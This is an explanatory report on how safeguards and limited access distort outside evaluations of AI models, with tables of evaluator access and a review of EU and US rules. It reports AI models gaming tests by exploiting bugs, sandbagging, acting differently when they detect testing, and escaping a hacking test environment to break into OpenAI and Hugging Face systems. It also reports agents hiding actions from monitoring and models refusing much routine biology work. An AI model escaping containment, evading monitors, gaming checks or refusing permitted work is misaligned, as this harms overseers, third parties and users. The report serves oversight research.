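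Scaffolding, the software built around a model, can make the model more capable and produce help that the bare model would have withheld, according to the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026). A trial that gives people only an ordinary chat window may therefore underestimate uplift, because the model has fewer tools and refuses more.

Some of the difficulty lay in the physical work. Both groups in the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, probably because video shows people how to handle cells and equipment. A model without safeguards would have had the same disadvantage.

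In a post for METR (2026), one of the trial's organisers describes such trials as measuring a model's maximum capability combined with participants' ability to use it. Safeguards also affect the outcome, so a null result can come from a model that lacks the capability, participants who use it poorly, or safeguards that block its help.

### Repeating a trial with newer models

The organiser proposes large trials about twice a year to check whether quicker benchmarks still predict what people can do. The 2025 result would serve as a baseline, but later results will be comparable only if the safeguards stay the same or the researchers measure their effect. Public models now block much more ordinary biology. LatchBio found that the models it tested refused between 7 and 74 per cent of routine biology tasks when asked to do them directly. GPT-5.5's API alone blocked 40 per cent. If researchers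 repeated the laboratory trial with public models like these, they could find less uplift than in 2025 even though the underlying models were far more capable.

The mistake could affect estimates of risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* found that forecasters' estimates of biological risk moved into a notably narrower range after they had seen the laboratory trial's results and each other's predictions. The forecasters also predicted that if a future trial showed a fivefold uplift, the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would be twice as high. A trial that used heavily filtered models might never show that uplift, and forecasters could wrongly take the low figure as reassurance about the models themselves.

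### What a trial report needs to disclose

Vaccaro and colleagues recommend that participants use the same interface the public would have, which builds the safeguards into the result. They also recommend testing people alone, the model alone and the two together, which helps to separate a weak model from unskilled users. To separate either of these from safeguards, a trial report needs the same details of access and counts of blocked requests as a careful benchmark report. It also needs to include:

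- whether each model was the ordinary or a helpful-only version
- whether participants who met a refusal then rephrased, switched models or gave up
- how the same version scored without a person, or on written questions about the same steps if the work was physical, with refusals counted separately from wrong answers
- how much training in prompting the participants had received
- the smallest uplift that the trial had a good chance of detecting

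If refusals were rare and the model did well alone, a null result is more likely to come from prompting, physical skill or chance. If the model did badly alone without refusing, it may lack the ability. If the model refused to help with steps participants needed, the trial can't show what it could have helped them do. A low refusal count is less reassuring if the model deliberately gives wrong answers. Zhang and colleagues suggest that plausible but misleading answers may deter people better than refusals, which prompt a determined user to look elsewhere. If a developer followed that advice, a trial could record no uplift and no refusals, so researchers would also need experts to read a sample of the conversations.

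The most direct solution is to add a third group that uses a helpful-only version of the model. In the invented example where the public model refuses two steps, 12.5 per cent of the internet group would finish, compared with 20 per cent of those using the public model and 51 per cent of those using the helpful-only one. The 31-percentage-point difference between the last two groups would be the effect of the safeguards. A third group of the same size would require 50 per cent more participants. The laboratory trial cost $1.9 million, but the organiser writes that most of the costs are fixed, so the extra group might raise the total by much less than half.

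Researchers who can't afford a third group could send the refused requests from the chat logs to a helpful-only version of the model and ask experts how useful its answers would have been. This would show how much help the safeguards withheld, but not whether participants would have succeeded with that help.

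## What access evaluators have received, and what rules ask for

An outsider can test a helpful-only model, or a model with its filters off, only if the developer provides one. Developers have provided such models more often since 2025, but the terms vary between evaluators, and companies publish only some of them. The table covers outside tests whose terms are at least partly known. A question mark means a detail is undisclosed or unconfirmed.

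| Evaluator | Model | Published | Classifiers | Helpful-only version | Fine-tuning | Reasoning visible | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment Research Center | Early versions of GPT-4 | March 2023 | ? | ? | No | Not applicable | ? |
| METR | GPT-5 | August 2025 | ? | ? | ? | Yes | ? |
| Biology and hacking specialists | GPT-5 | August 2025 | Tested with and without safeguards | Yes, for a panel of biology experts | ? | ? | ? |
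| OpenAI and Anthropic | Each other's public models | August 2025 | Some off | No | ? | ? | ? |
| Apollo Research and UK AISI | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | ? | ? | ? | ? | Less than a week |
| SecureBio | GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | Off for biology | No | ? | ? | ? |
| METR and SecureBio | GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | ? | Yes | ? | Yes, for METR | ? |
| METR | Claude Mythos 5.1 (same weights as Fable 5.1) | September 2026 | Looser than on Fable 5.1 | ? | ? | Yes | 10 business days |
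| UK AISI | Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | Off for hacking on Astra, ? on Mythos Preview | ? | ? | ? | ? |

### From GPT-4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5

Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit whose evaluation team later became METR, tested whether the model could copy itself and gather resources without human help. The model failed, but OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* (2023) reports that the centre had only early versions and could not fine-tune them. The released version was better at solving problems and could handle longer texts. OpenAI acknowledged that a reliable judgement would require the centre to fine-tune and test that version.

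Later evaluators tested versions closer to the released product. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, OpenAI said it gave outside assessors both early versions and final launch candidates of o3. The American and British government institutes that tested o1 still described their findings cautiously, as "a partial assessment of model capabilities at a particular point in time" (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024).

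OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) explains that organisations testing GPT-5 for hacking and biology risks had versions with and without safeguards, so they could measure what the safeguards were hiding. OpenAI also gave a helpful-only version to a panel of biology experts, who tested it on their own scenarios and judged how much it would help a novice compared with an expert like themselves. By default, though, OpenAI gives outsiders the version it intends to release, and it offers deeper access only when it thinks a test needs it.

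OpenAI states in *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) that METR and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, have had access to its models' reasoning in evaluations starting with GPT-5. Charnock and colleagues add that OpenAI once assured METR that METR's findings didn't contradict OpenAI's internal results. That assurance is useful, but METR could not check the internal results itself.

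Governments also received altered versions of models, mainly to test safeguards. According to TMCnet's *OpenAI Deepens Security Partnerships with US CAISI and UK AISI*, the UK institute received versions of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 with some protections removed, and sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its biological safeguards. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes early access for the American institute, which found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent. Neither project set out to measure the models' knowledge of biology.

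In the summer of 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models. Anthropic's account is *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic–OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (2025). Each company relaxed some of the filters that would have interrupted the tests, but the models kept their trained refusals. The companies were testing for misaligned behaviour, so the results are not evidence about dangerous capabilities. They do show that both companies recognised that filters can interfere with tests and were willing to relax them for a competitor.

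Apollo and the UK institute had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to Charnock and colleagues, though elsewhere their paper says outside evaluators had one week for both Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5. They argue that with three weeks or less, evaluators can usually run existing tests but can't design new ones, build scaffolding or repeat failed runs. Apollo was concerned that Sonnet 4.5's low rate of deception might be partly due to the model's awareness that it was being tested, and a week leaves little time to investigate that.

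### Deeper access in 2026

For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR access to both the final model and a version without refusals, along with the raw reasoning. METR does not state how long it had access or whether it could fine-tune either version.

Even with this access, METR could not settle on a score, because GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated by exploiting bugs in the tests or using strategies the tasks didn't allow. METR was estimating the model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The estimate was about 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating attempts as failures, 71 hours if it excluded them, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. Testers face the same choice with blocked answers, and access to a helpful-only version did not resolve it for cheating.

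METR considered none of these figures robust. It still concluded that the model did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, based partly on benchmark scores that OpenAI had measured itself and partly on the long-term trend.

METR's work on Claude Mythos 5.1 depended even more on the developer. In a statement that Anthropic printed in its system card, METR called the work a "preliminary assessment" of the model's ability to do AI research. Its main evidence was Anthropic's scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an Anthropic employee. METR also ran a few tests of its own over ten business days.

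METR concluded that Mythos 5.1 was probably unable to fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. A source it could not disclose made it more confident about the upper bound on the model's abilities, so outsiders can't check one of the pieces of evidence most relevant to an argument that the model lacks a capability. METR noted that it had not set out to verify whether Anthropic had followed its policies on any specific threshold.

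METR tested the version of the model with looser safeguards. The looser safeguards may matter less for AI research than for biology, but in its statement METR doesn't mention whether Anthropic's filter on AI-research requests was active or how often the model refused.

The UK institute tested GPT-6 Astra before its release with OpenAI's hacking classifiers turned off, The Next Web reported in September. According to OpenAI (2026), some outside hacking tests use lowered safeguards to measure underlying capability. The institute has also tested Claude Mythos Preview on its simulated company network.

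As far as the published accounts show, outsiders did not fine-tune any of the closed models in the table. OpenAI asked outside assessors to review its fine-tuning of gpt-oss rather than repeat it, because few organisations outside the major laboratories have the necessary infrastructure and expertise. That is a good reason when training costs millions of dollars, but not when it means fine-tuning on one solved problem, which was enough to unlock both sandbagging models in the UK institute's auditing exercise.

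### Who decides what evaluators publish

Developers also influence what the public learns from these tests. Contract excerpts published by OpenAI require evaluators to submit their work for written approval and to keep confidential anything they learn from an unreleased model. The results most useful for measuring capability come from helpful-only versions. OpenAI doesn't sell these versions, so what evaluators learned from one would stay confidential even after the ordinary version went on sale, unless OpenAI approved the results. In one excerpt, the duty of confidentiality ends after two years, except for trade secrets.

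OpenAI reviewed and approved METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol, and METR reports that the review did not change the post's conclusions or tone. But METR says OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on private information. METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

### Trusted access for academics

Academics without a contract to test models before release can apply to a trusted access programme. Anthropic limits direct access to Mythos 5.1 to vetted people and organisations. Its Life Sciences Verification Program relaxes the biology safeguards. When Anthropic released the model in September 2026, it planned to relax the hacking safeguards "in the near future" through a separate Cyber Verification Program.

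A biologist with this access could ask Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 the same questions and publish both scores, much as ExploitGym did for GPT-5.5 with its filters on and off.

This route has several limits:

- The company decides who gets in.
- Approval covers a particular field, so a biologist could not use it to test hacking.
- The model keeps its trained refusals.
- Customers get access to a model on sale, so their results usually come too late to affect the decision to release it.

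Academics with private test questions may also need an exemption from data-retention rules like the one that kept ARC Prize from testing Fable 5. OpenAI has agreed not to store data from some contracted evaluators.

Some academics negotiate an individual agreement instead, as Lee and Brumley did for Mythos Preview.

### What embedded evaluators examine

Evaluators have recently gained much deeper access to companies, but mostly to investigate alignment and monitoring. In June, METR explained that testing a model before release could not show whether it had learned to evade monitoring, because finding out "requires deep access to internal systems". METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes earlier access, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR their most capable internal models, with raw reasoning, so that it could assess the risk from misaligned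 agents inside the companies.

The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, then each sent one researcher to OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August 2026. They could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff, but OpenAI staff accompanied them and their company-issued devices could not leave the building. The researchers found a way for agents to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary.

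Outside researchers also investigated the July attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they had six days on site in total, and so much material that they "had to heavily delegate our analysis to AI agents", which they considered much less reliable than human researchers.

In September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". In November OpenAI signed agreements with the research organisations Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Anthropic has its own arrangements. The last column of the table shows whether each arrangement includes tests of dangerous capabilities.

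| Evaluator and company | Subject | People or time | Tests of dangerous capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI | Monitoring of internal agents | One researcher each, about three weeks | No |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people, four months | No |
| METR at OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | ? | No |
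| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with about eight more planned for 2027 | No |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Models' internal workings during training | ? | No |
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and company practices | Six people | Possible, but not specified |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Chemical and biological chapter of a risk report | ? | Reviews Anthropic's evidence |
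| Faculty at Anthropic | Model evaluations and adversarial testing, among other work | Arrangement still in progress | Probably |

The agreement with METR, whose terms thezvi quotes, mentions "elicitation experiments" for finding misaligned behaviour that OpenAI's own tests may have missed. METR can sample versions of the model from different points in training, which might also help to measure hidden capabilities, but it did not agree to do that.

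The access is also narrower than an employee's. OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo on grounds of feasibility, security or intellectual property, and it chooses which staff Apollo may interview. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes a critic objecting that assessors cannot read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for such evaluations, that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors, and that they can ask to speak to other employees.

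Anthropic has given METR more access. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public. This access would probably be enough for METR to make a serious attempt to elicit dangerous capabilities, if it chose to and Anthropic supplied a suitable model.

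SecureBio is in the lowest of Anthropic's three access tiers and needs approval to publish. It is reviewing Anthropic's account of the chemical and biological risks. The review can find a weak argument or a missing test, but will not uncover an ability that Anthropic's own tests failed to bring out. Anthropic will consider giving SecureBio more access after the review. Anthropic's planned work with Faculty, Accenture's AI business, comes closest to capability testing, but Anthropic has not published what access Faculty will have.

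### What European rules require

The EU's AI Act requires companies to evaluate general-purpose models that pose systemic risks, but it doesn't require them to let outsiders test the models before release. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) goes further. Companies can sign it to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, and Meta refused.

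Before releasing a model, signatories to the Code must test it themselves and have qualified independent evaluators test it too. Independent testing is not required if the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the full process, or if the company has looked for a qualified evaluator and failed to find one. The Code suggests searching through a public call open for 20 business days.

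The appendices require signatories to minimise the risk of underestimating a model by failing to bring out its abilities. They must use methods such as fine-tuning, better scaffolding and more computing time, and their efforts must at least match those of realistic attackers. An evaluator using only a safeguarded endpoint would struggle to meet this standard.

The Code also requires "appropriate" access, information and time. Charnock and colleagues explain that "appropriate" can mean best practice, the state of the art, or more innovative methods. They propose a level of access for each, from queries with minimal information, through limited access to a model's internals, to full access with comprehensive information. Because best practice depends on what companies do, a company can meet the lowest standard by giving evaluators little access if its competitors also give little.

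The Code is more specific about time, treating at least 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations. The outside evaluators of Sonnet 4.5 had a week at most, and METR had half the recommended time with Mythos 5.1. These shorter periods don't prove that Anthropic broke the Code, since METR's own tests were only a supplement to its other evidence and the figure doesn't apply to every evaluation. Charnock and colleagues also point out that allowing 20 days could delay a release, and that the model may change so much in that time that the evaluators' version no longer matches the released one.

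The Code's clearest answer to the problem of blocked questions applies after release. As part of monitoring a model on the market, signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to three things:

- the most capable version on sale
- the reasoning that version produces
- the version with the fewest safeguards for the risk in question, such as a helpful-only model if one exists, along with its reasoning where available

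Companies can provide this access through an API, on their own premises or on hardware they supply. They must not train on the evaluators' questions without permission, or retaliate against evaluators who follow the Code's rules on responsible testing.

On paper, this is better than trusted access for an academic who wants to measure capability, because it includes models without trained refusals. But companies publish the criteria for choosing evaluators, so an academic can't demand access. A company that has never made a helpful-only version can instead offer the least restricted version it has. Models that are as safe as an earlier one are exempt here too.

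The Commission has stronger powers under the AI Act. Its AI Office can evaluate a model when a company's documents don't settle whether the company has complied, or when it is investigating a systemic risk, especially after a warning from the Act's scientific panel. It can appoint independent experts and demand access to the model through an API or other technical means, including source code. If a company refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act set August 2026 as the start date for enforcing these rules on general-purpose models.

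The Commission can ask for access beyond the public API, which could in principle include a model with its filters off. The Act doesn't mention helpful-only versions, so it is unclear whether the Commission could make a company train one.

### Voluntary standards and American rules

AEF-1, a voluntary standard that sets minimum conditions for outside evaluations, calls for "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated". Charnock and colleagues criticise both AEF-1 and the Code for not specifying when each kind of access is necessary.

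OpenAI's playbook asks evaluators to describe the safeguards on the system they tested, explain whether refusals affected the results, and count the affected attempts. It also asks them to describe a score as a lower bound if performance was still improving when they ran out of budget. In the UK institute's simulated network attacks, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59 per cent, and results were still improving at 100 million.

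These requests would fill many of the gaps in the record, but they place the burden on evaluators, who may not know which filters a developer left on. METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol came out four weeks after the playbook and gives no refusal count. Refusals may have been rare because METR was testing software tasks, but readers can't tell.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework that covers their use of outside assessors. When they release a new model, they must also report how far outside evaluators were involved. The law sets no minimum for access, so a company could comply by reporting that no outsider had tested the model. Under Anthropic's single compliance framework for the California law and the EU Code, outside evaluators may test a model "with harmlessness training, without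 it, or both".

In September 2026, six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is voluntary (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). OpenAI described its commitment under the accord as "independent assessments of our safety controls" (ITPro, *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*). An assessor could meet that description by confirming that a model's filters work, without testing the model with them off.

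## The case for and against giving evaluators unsafeguarded models

Developers mostly decide which version of a model an outside evaluator gets, and the version limits what the evaluator can honestly conclude.

| Access | Strongest conclusion it supports | Evidence lost without it |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | The public can get at least this much help today | How the product treats real requests, including blocks and substitutions |
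| Classifiers off | The model can do at least this much, and its own refusals account for a known share of the failures | Answers to every question the filters would block |
| Helpful-only model | Repeated failure with good tools is fair evidence against the ability, if this version matches the released one on harmless tasks | Answers to questions the released model would decline |
| Fine-tuning | If training on correct examples of the task brings no gain, the model probably lacks the ability | Abilities that training has buried or that the model withholds, and what customers who can fine-tune could get |

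An evaluator needs the first row as well as the others, because testing a helpful-only model doesn't show how well the product refuses. Fine-tuning also works poorly on its own, because any filters left on can block the retrained model's answers.

### The deployed system is what matters

Cen and Alur, computer scientists at Stanford and MIT, make a good case for testing the system people use. They compare four things a company could open to an auditor: the training data, the training procedure, the model's design without its weights, and the finished model. Only the finished model supports firm conclusions about behaviour, because the same data and procedure can produce models that behave differently. They would therefore require at least query access, which exposes few trade secrets and lets an auditor reuse one standard test on systems built in different ways. Human hiring managers might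 act differently for an auditor, but Cen and Alur consider a queried AI system certain to behave as it would in practice.

Their main example is a New York City law that requires bias audits of hiring software. The auditor wants to know how often the software selects people from different groups, and can estimate this by sampling its output. Applicants deal only with the whole system, so its behaviour with a component removed is irrelevant.

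A model's abilities without its filters are relevant to evaluating dangerous capabilities, because attackers look for ways around the filters and companies switch some of them off for approved customers. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) point out in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that an auditor who can only query a system can't study its filters separately from the model behind them.

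Cen and Alur's argument is compatible with giving evaluators an unsafeguarded model, because someone who sends questions to a helpful-only model also has only query access. Their reasoning supports examining a finished model by querying it, but doesn't settle which finished model to query. They accept that query access isn't enough in every context, and one unsolved problem they list is making sure that a system behaves the same way in an audit as in use.

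That problem has become more pressing as models have learned to recognise tests. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes an experiment with OpenAI's o3. When researchers removed the model's reasoning about being tested, its rate of covert misbehaviour rose from 13.2 to 24.2 per cent. When they inserted such reasoning, the rate fell from 24.5 to 18.6 per cent. The experiment measured misbehaviour, not capability, and Apollo's business is testing models, so it benefits from arguments for deeper access. Still, the results suggest that models do not always behave the same way when queried as they do in use.

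Cen and Alur's point about training does show a weakness in helpful-only models. Their weights differ from the released model's, so testing them gives only indirect evidence about the product. Evaluators should therefore also test the released model with its classifiers off.

### Leaks and misuse

NDTV reports that Anthropic and OpenAI sought considerable control over what outside reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. To judge a risk, an evaluator may need information that the company considers secret.

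Charnock and colleagues favour wider access but describe the security concerns in more detail. A malicious evaluator could use a helpful-only model to plan a cyberattack. Evaluators who can fine-tune a model and inspect its classifiers learn how to get past the safeguards, and their notes would be valuable to attackers. Evaluators who work for several companies could accidentally pass know-how from one to another.

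Most of this work doesn't require giving anyone the weights. An auditor who works on the model through the developer's servers could in principle fine-tune it, study its internal activity and use that activity to design attacks. In Casper and colleagues' list of the techniques available at each level of access, this auditor can do everything that someone holding the weights can, except copy them. In practice, an interface that allows this is hard to build. Casper and colleagues described combining breadth, flexibility and security as an open research problem, and some kinds of internal data would let a user reconstruct the weights.

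An interface can't stop an evaluator from misusing the answers or talking about them afterwards. Casper and colleagues cite precedents from other industries for managing these risks. The International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 inspectors, from about 80 countries, to visit nuclear sites. Financial auditors sign confidentiality terms, and American law restricts their conflicts of interest. Charnock and colleagues also suggest accounts that expire automatically and logs of every file an evaluator opens.

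Casper and colleagues also argue that a company's own staff may be more likely than auditors to pass know-how to competitors, because AI companies constantly recruit each other's researchers. That comparison is fair for trade secrets. They are less sure that, without legal support, a company could enforce its rules on visiting auditors as firmly as on employees.

Charnock and colleagues call leaks unlikely but don't estimate how often they would happen. They place helpful-only models and removable classifiers in the lowest of their three access levels. The middle level adds fine-tuning without filters on the training examples, which they consider clearly feasible for the leading companies. Apart from security, the burden they take most seriously is staff time, which is scarce just before a release. Common standards and a single contact person for each evaluator would save some of that time.

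The extra risk is smallest when a developer already has a helpful-only model for its own tests and lets a few vetted people query it under supervision.

### Tests that cause harm

In July 2026, several OpenAI models broke out of their test environment while OpenAI was running them on ExploitGym, the hacking benchmark described earlier. OpenAI had reduced the models' refusals of hacking requests for the evaluation and, according to Tarre (2026) in *OpenAI & Hugging Face probe AI cyber security incident*, disabled the usual safeguards against high-risk hacking. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the models got around controls meant to keep them off the internet, then compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and of Hugging Face's systems. An internal research model about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol was mainly responsible.

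The break-in is the best argument against unsafeguarded testing, because it came from the kind of test that gives the most information. Filters like those that stopped GPT-5.5 on the same benchmark would probably have prevented it, but they would also have prevented the measurement.

Outside evaluators have had similar failures. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had reached the internet and other systems during hacking tests. Reuters reports that Anthropic attributed them to a misconfigured environment at a third party. Anthropic reviewed the incidents with Irregular, an outside tester, and found that the two affected organisations it managed to contact had not noticed anything. OpenAI then reported that its models had accessed the public internet during third-party tests with reduced safeguards. In one case, the UK institute had deliberately allowed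 internet access so that the agents could work like real attackers, and had turned the classifiers off.

Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of its unreleased models for several weeks, briefly paused its own, and suspended some higher-risk training. During those weeks outsiders could learn nothing new about the hacking ability of those models, so the unsafe tests had created a gap in the evidence much like the one refusals create.

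Anthropic has since resumed the tests with new safeguards. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the company says it has asked every organisation that tests unreleased models with reduced hacking safeguards to follow new practices. According to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*, the company blamed "a failure of operational security" and two faults in the models, which rationalised their actions and were willing to cause harm to complete a narrow task. Better containment would address only the first of these three causes.

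It is hard to say how often such tests would go wrong. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) treats the Hugging Face break-in as a single event, with safety settings deliberately relaxed, so it can't show how often such failures happen. The break-in does prove that isolation can fail against a capable system. The paper also notes that the records of the runs had been altered, so the test environment's own logs can't be the only evidence that nothing escaped, and someone needs to monitor the boundary from outside.

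The incident also weakens the assumption that a test without safeguards gives the true score. According to Angulo and colleagues, OpenAI first said that the break-in reached the answers, while independent investigators concluded that the attack was aimed at the scoring system. OpenAI and the investigators agree that the models had also obtained the answers by another route during the runs. Anyone who counted those answers as solved tasks would have overestimated the models' skill at the tasks.

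The danger comes from agents with tools. A helpful-only model that answers written questions about viruses, with no internet access and no way to run code, can't break into anything. Its answers may be hazardous to publish, but evaluators can handle them like any other sensitive document. The July incidents therefore strongly support requiring good containment before anyone runs a hacking agent, but they give little reason to refuse evaluators a helpful-only model for tests of knowledge.

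Nobody independent has the job of checking that containment. The Next Web's *Anthropic has resumed the tests in which its models attacked real companies* points out that evaluators work under contract to the companies, which generally set the conditions, and that no regulator inspects the test environment. It also acknowledges that such testing is hard to avoid.

### Developers already run these tests

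A company that tests helpful-only models itself can reasonably doubt that an outsider would add much. It knows how it trained the model and has working fine-tuning code. Casper and colleagues, who want more outside access, acknowledge that developers often spend weeks or months choosing fine-tuning settings. An outsider starting from scratch in a ten-day evaluation would probably fine-tune the model less well and could miss abilities that the company had found.

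Outsiders also check the argument a company builds on its scores. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that the catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable Anthropic model, automating research was very low. METR (2026) reviewed that section with access to some unpublished material, and its original review concluded: "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." METR adds that the report relies substantially on evidence the public can't see, including Anthropic's internal tests of research ability and a staff survey. METR judged how well the evidence supported the claim and didn't establish that Anthropic's tests had missed an ability, so its review is a better argument for letting outsiders read a company's evidence than for letting them repeat its tests.

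Anthropic's decision in May 2025 to apply stricter protections against weapons misuse to Claude Opus 4 supports outside testing more directly. Anthropic cited its own results and reports from some outside testers that the model "performed qualitatively differently from any model they previously tested". Specialists who test models from several companies can make that comparison, but a developer usually can't because it doesn't have its competitors' unsafeguarded models.

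Outside evaluators are not always independent of the companies they assess. Anthropic has named Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for the work directly, although the two companies already run a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* describes an open letter in which a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Some non-profits avoid this conflict by using their own funding.

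Apollo Research proposes a parity rule, under which outside evaluators should get access equivalent to what a company's own evaluators relied on, unless the company can show that they don't need it. A developer that built a helpful-only model because the ordinary one refused too many questions would struggle to explain why outsiders should use the ordinary one. A drawback of the rule is that a company could avoid sharing a helpful-only model by never making one.

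### Scores that overstate the danger

Companies can also reasonably object that a score without safeguards makes a product look more dangerous than it is. When OpenAI reported the third-party incidents, it stressed that the set-ups "did not reflect ordinary deployment". In an earlier post on national-security testing, Anthropic listed physical constraints, specialised equipment, human expertise and practical difficulties among the barriers that remain even as models improve. A newspaper that reported only GPT-5.5's unfiltered ExploitGym score would give readers a poor idea of what they could get from the version on sale.

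OpenAI's point is about safeguards, and publishing both scores with clear labels answers it. Anthropic's point is about everything else an attacker would need. A would-be weapons maker needs a laboratory whether or not the model refuses, so testing with the safeguards on wouldn't correct for that, though an uplift trial would come closer.

Better access can also correct scores that are too high. Charnock and colleagues expect evaluators with more time and information to overestimate models less often, because they can repeat tests and understand the results better.

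A company may delay a release or impose precautions it didn't need if a score is too high, and omit necessary precautions if it is too low. How much weight to give each error depends on the harm in question, and a more accurate test can't settle that.

### Arrangements between the extremes

Companies that won't hand over an unsafeguarded model have several other ways to let outsiders learn about it.

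| Arrangement | What the evaluator gains | What stays unverified |
|---|---|---|
| The developer runs the evaluator's tests | Scores from the unsafeguarded model without direct access to it | Which version answered, how much effort went into elicitation, and whether any runs are missing |
| Hosted fine-tuning | Training on the evaluator's own examples while the weights stay with the company | Whether the service removed some examples or trained with unsuitable settings |
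| On-site work | Close access to the model, documents and staff | Anything the company keeps off limits |
| A signed statement that internal results agree | A quick assurance that costs the company little | The internal results themselves |
| Publication of both scores | A public estimate of how much the safeguards hide | The quality of either test, if the developer ran both |

Casper and colleagues describe a practical way for a developer to run someone else's tests. The evaluator gets full access to a mock model and mock data, uses them to write and debug the tests, and then submits the tests for the developer to run on the real model and data. But good elicitation requires reading the failures and trying again, which is slow if every attempt goes through the developer's staff. The evaluator would also have to show the developer its private questions, unless software kept them hidden.

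Adding harmless questions that the evaluator had already put to the public model would give a partial check on which version answered.

Companies already sell hosted fine-tuning, and Casper and colleagues cite OpenAI's service for GPT-3.5. These services normally screen the training examples, which could keep evaluators from finding hidden abilities. In the UK institute's auditing exercise, one sandbagging model recovered its hacking ability only after training on a hacking example. If a service rejected that example, the evaluator could easily mistake the model's low score for a real limit. Charnock and colleagues therefore specify "unfiltered" fine-tuning.

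Evaluators can answer more questions on site than through any remote arrangement, but the public has to trust the few people who were there. According to NDTV, METR has proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff and prompt publication, and disclose access limits and redactions. Readers would then at least know which questions the evaluators couldn't pursue.

A signed statement is the weakest of these arrangements for dealing with blocked answers. Suppose a model scores 45 per cent when an evaluator tests it through a safeguarded endpoint, while the developer's helpful-only version scored 80 per cent on the same test. Because the evaluator's score is only a lower bound, the developer can truthfully sign a statement that its internal results don't contradict it. OpenAI's assurance to METR about GPT-5 had similar wording, although nothing suggests that it concealed such a gap.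 A more useful statement would give a number, for example that no internal version scored more than five points above the evaluator's result.

Charnock and colleagues describe three levels of disclosure about internal tests. The minimum is a yes-or-no assurance, the next is a description of the methods with sample sizes and margins of error, and the highest is the full reports and transcripts. The middle level would let an outsider judge whether the company had tried hard enough, without revealing the hazardous answers.

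Publishing both scores helps readers only if the developer also explains how it got them. Angulo and colleagues had two outside coders check 41 documents, including company releases and evaluation papers, for this kind of detail. Only 13 per cent reported how much effort or computing went into elicitation. The figure is rough because the coders often disagreed about when a category applied, but even on a generous reading, most documents lacked the information. The reporting form that Angulo and colleagues propose accepts "unknown" as an answer, which would suit an evaluator who can't find out which filters were on.

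Companies can combine these arrangements. Charnock and colleagues suggest that deeper access can partly make up for a short evaluation, because evaluators who can see log-probabilities need fewer samples. Extra documents help less when an evaluator has only a week to read them. They also warn that one kind of access can't fully replace another. For example, a complete description of the training data wouldn't show whether a model can still write an exploit after learning to refuse.

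### Facts, and who bears the risk

Tests can settle some of these disagreements. Comparing a model's results with safeguards on and off shows whether the safeguards are hiding an ability, and in hacking they clearly have. Harmless tasks can show whether a helpful-only model has lost general skill. But nobody has enough cases to estimate how often leaks and escapes happen. Until they do, the argument over leaks and dangerous tests is largely about who should bear an unknown risk.

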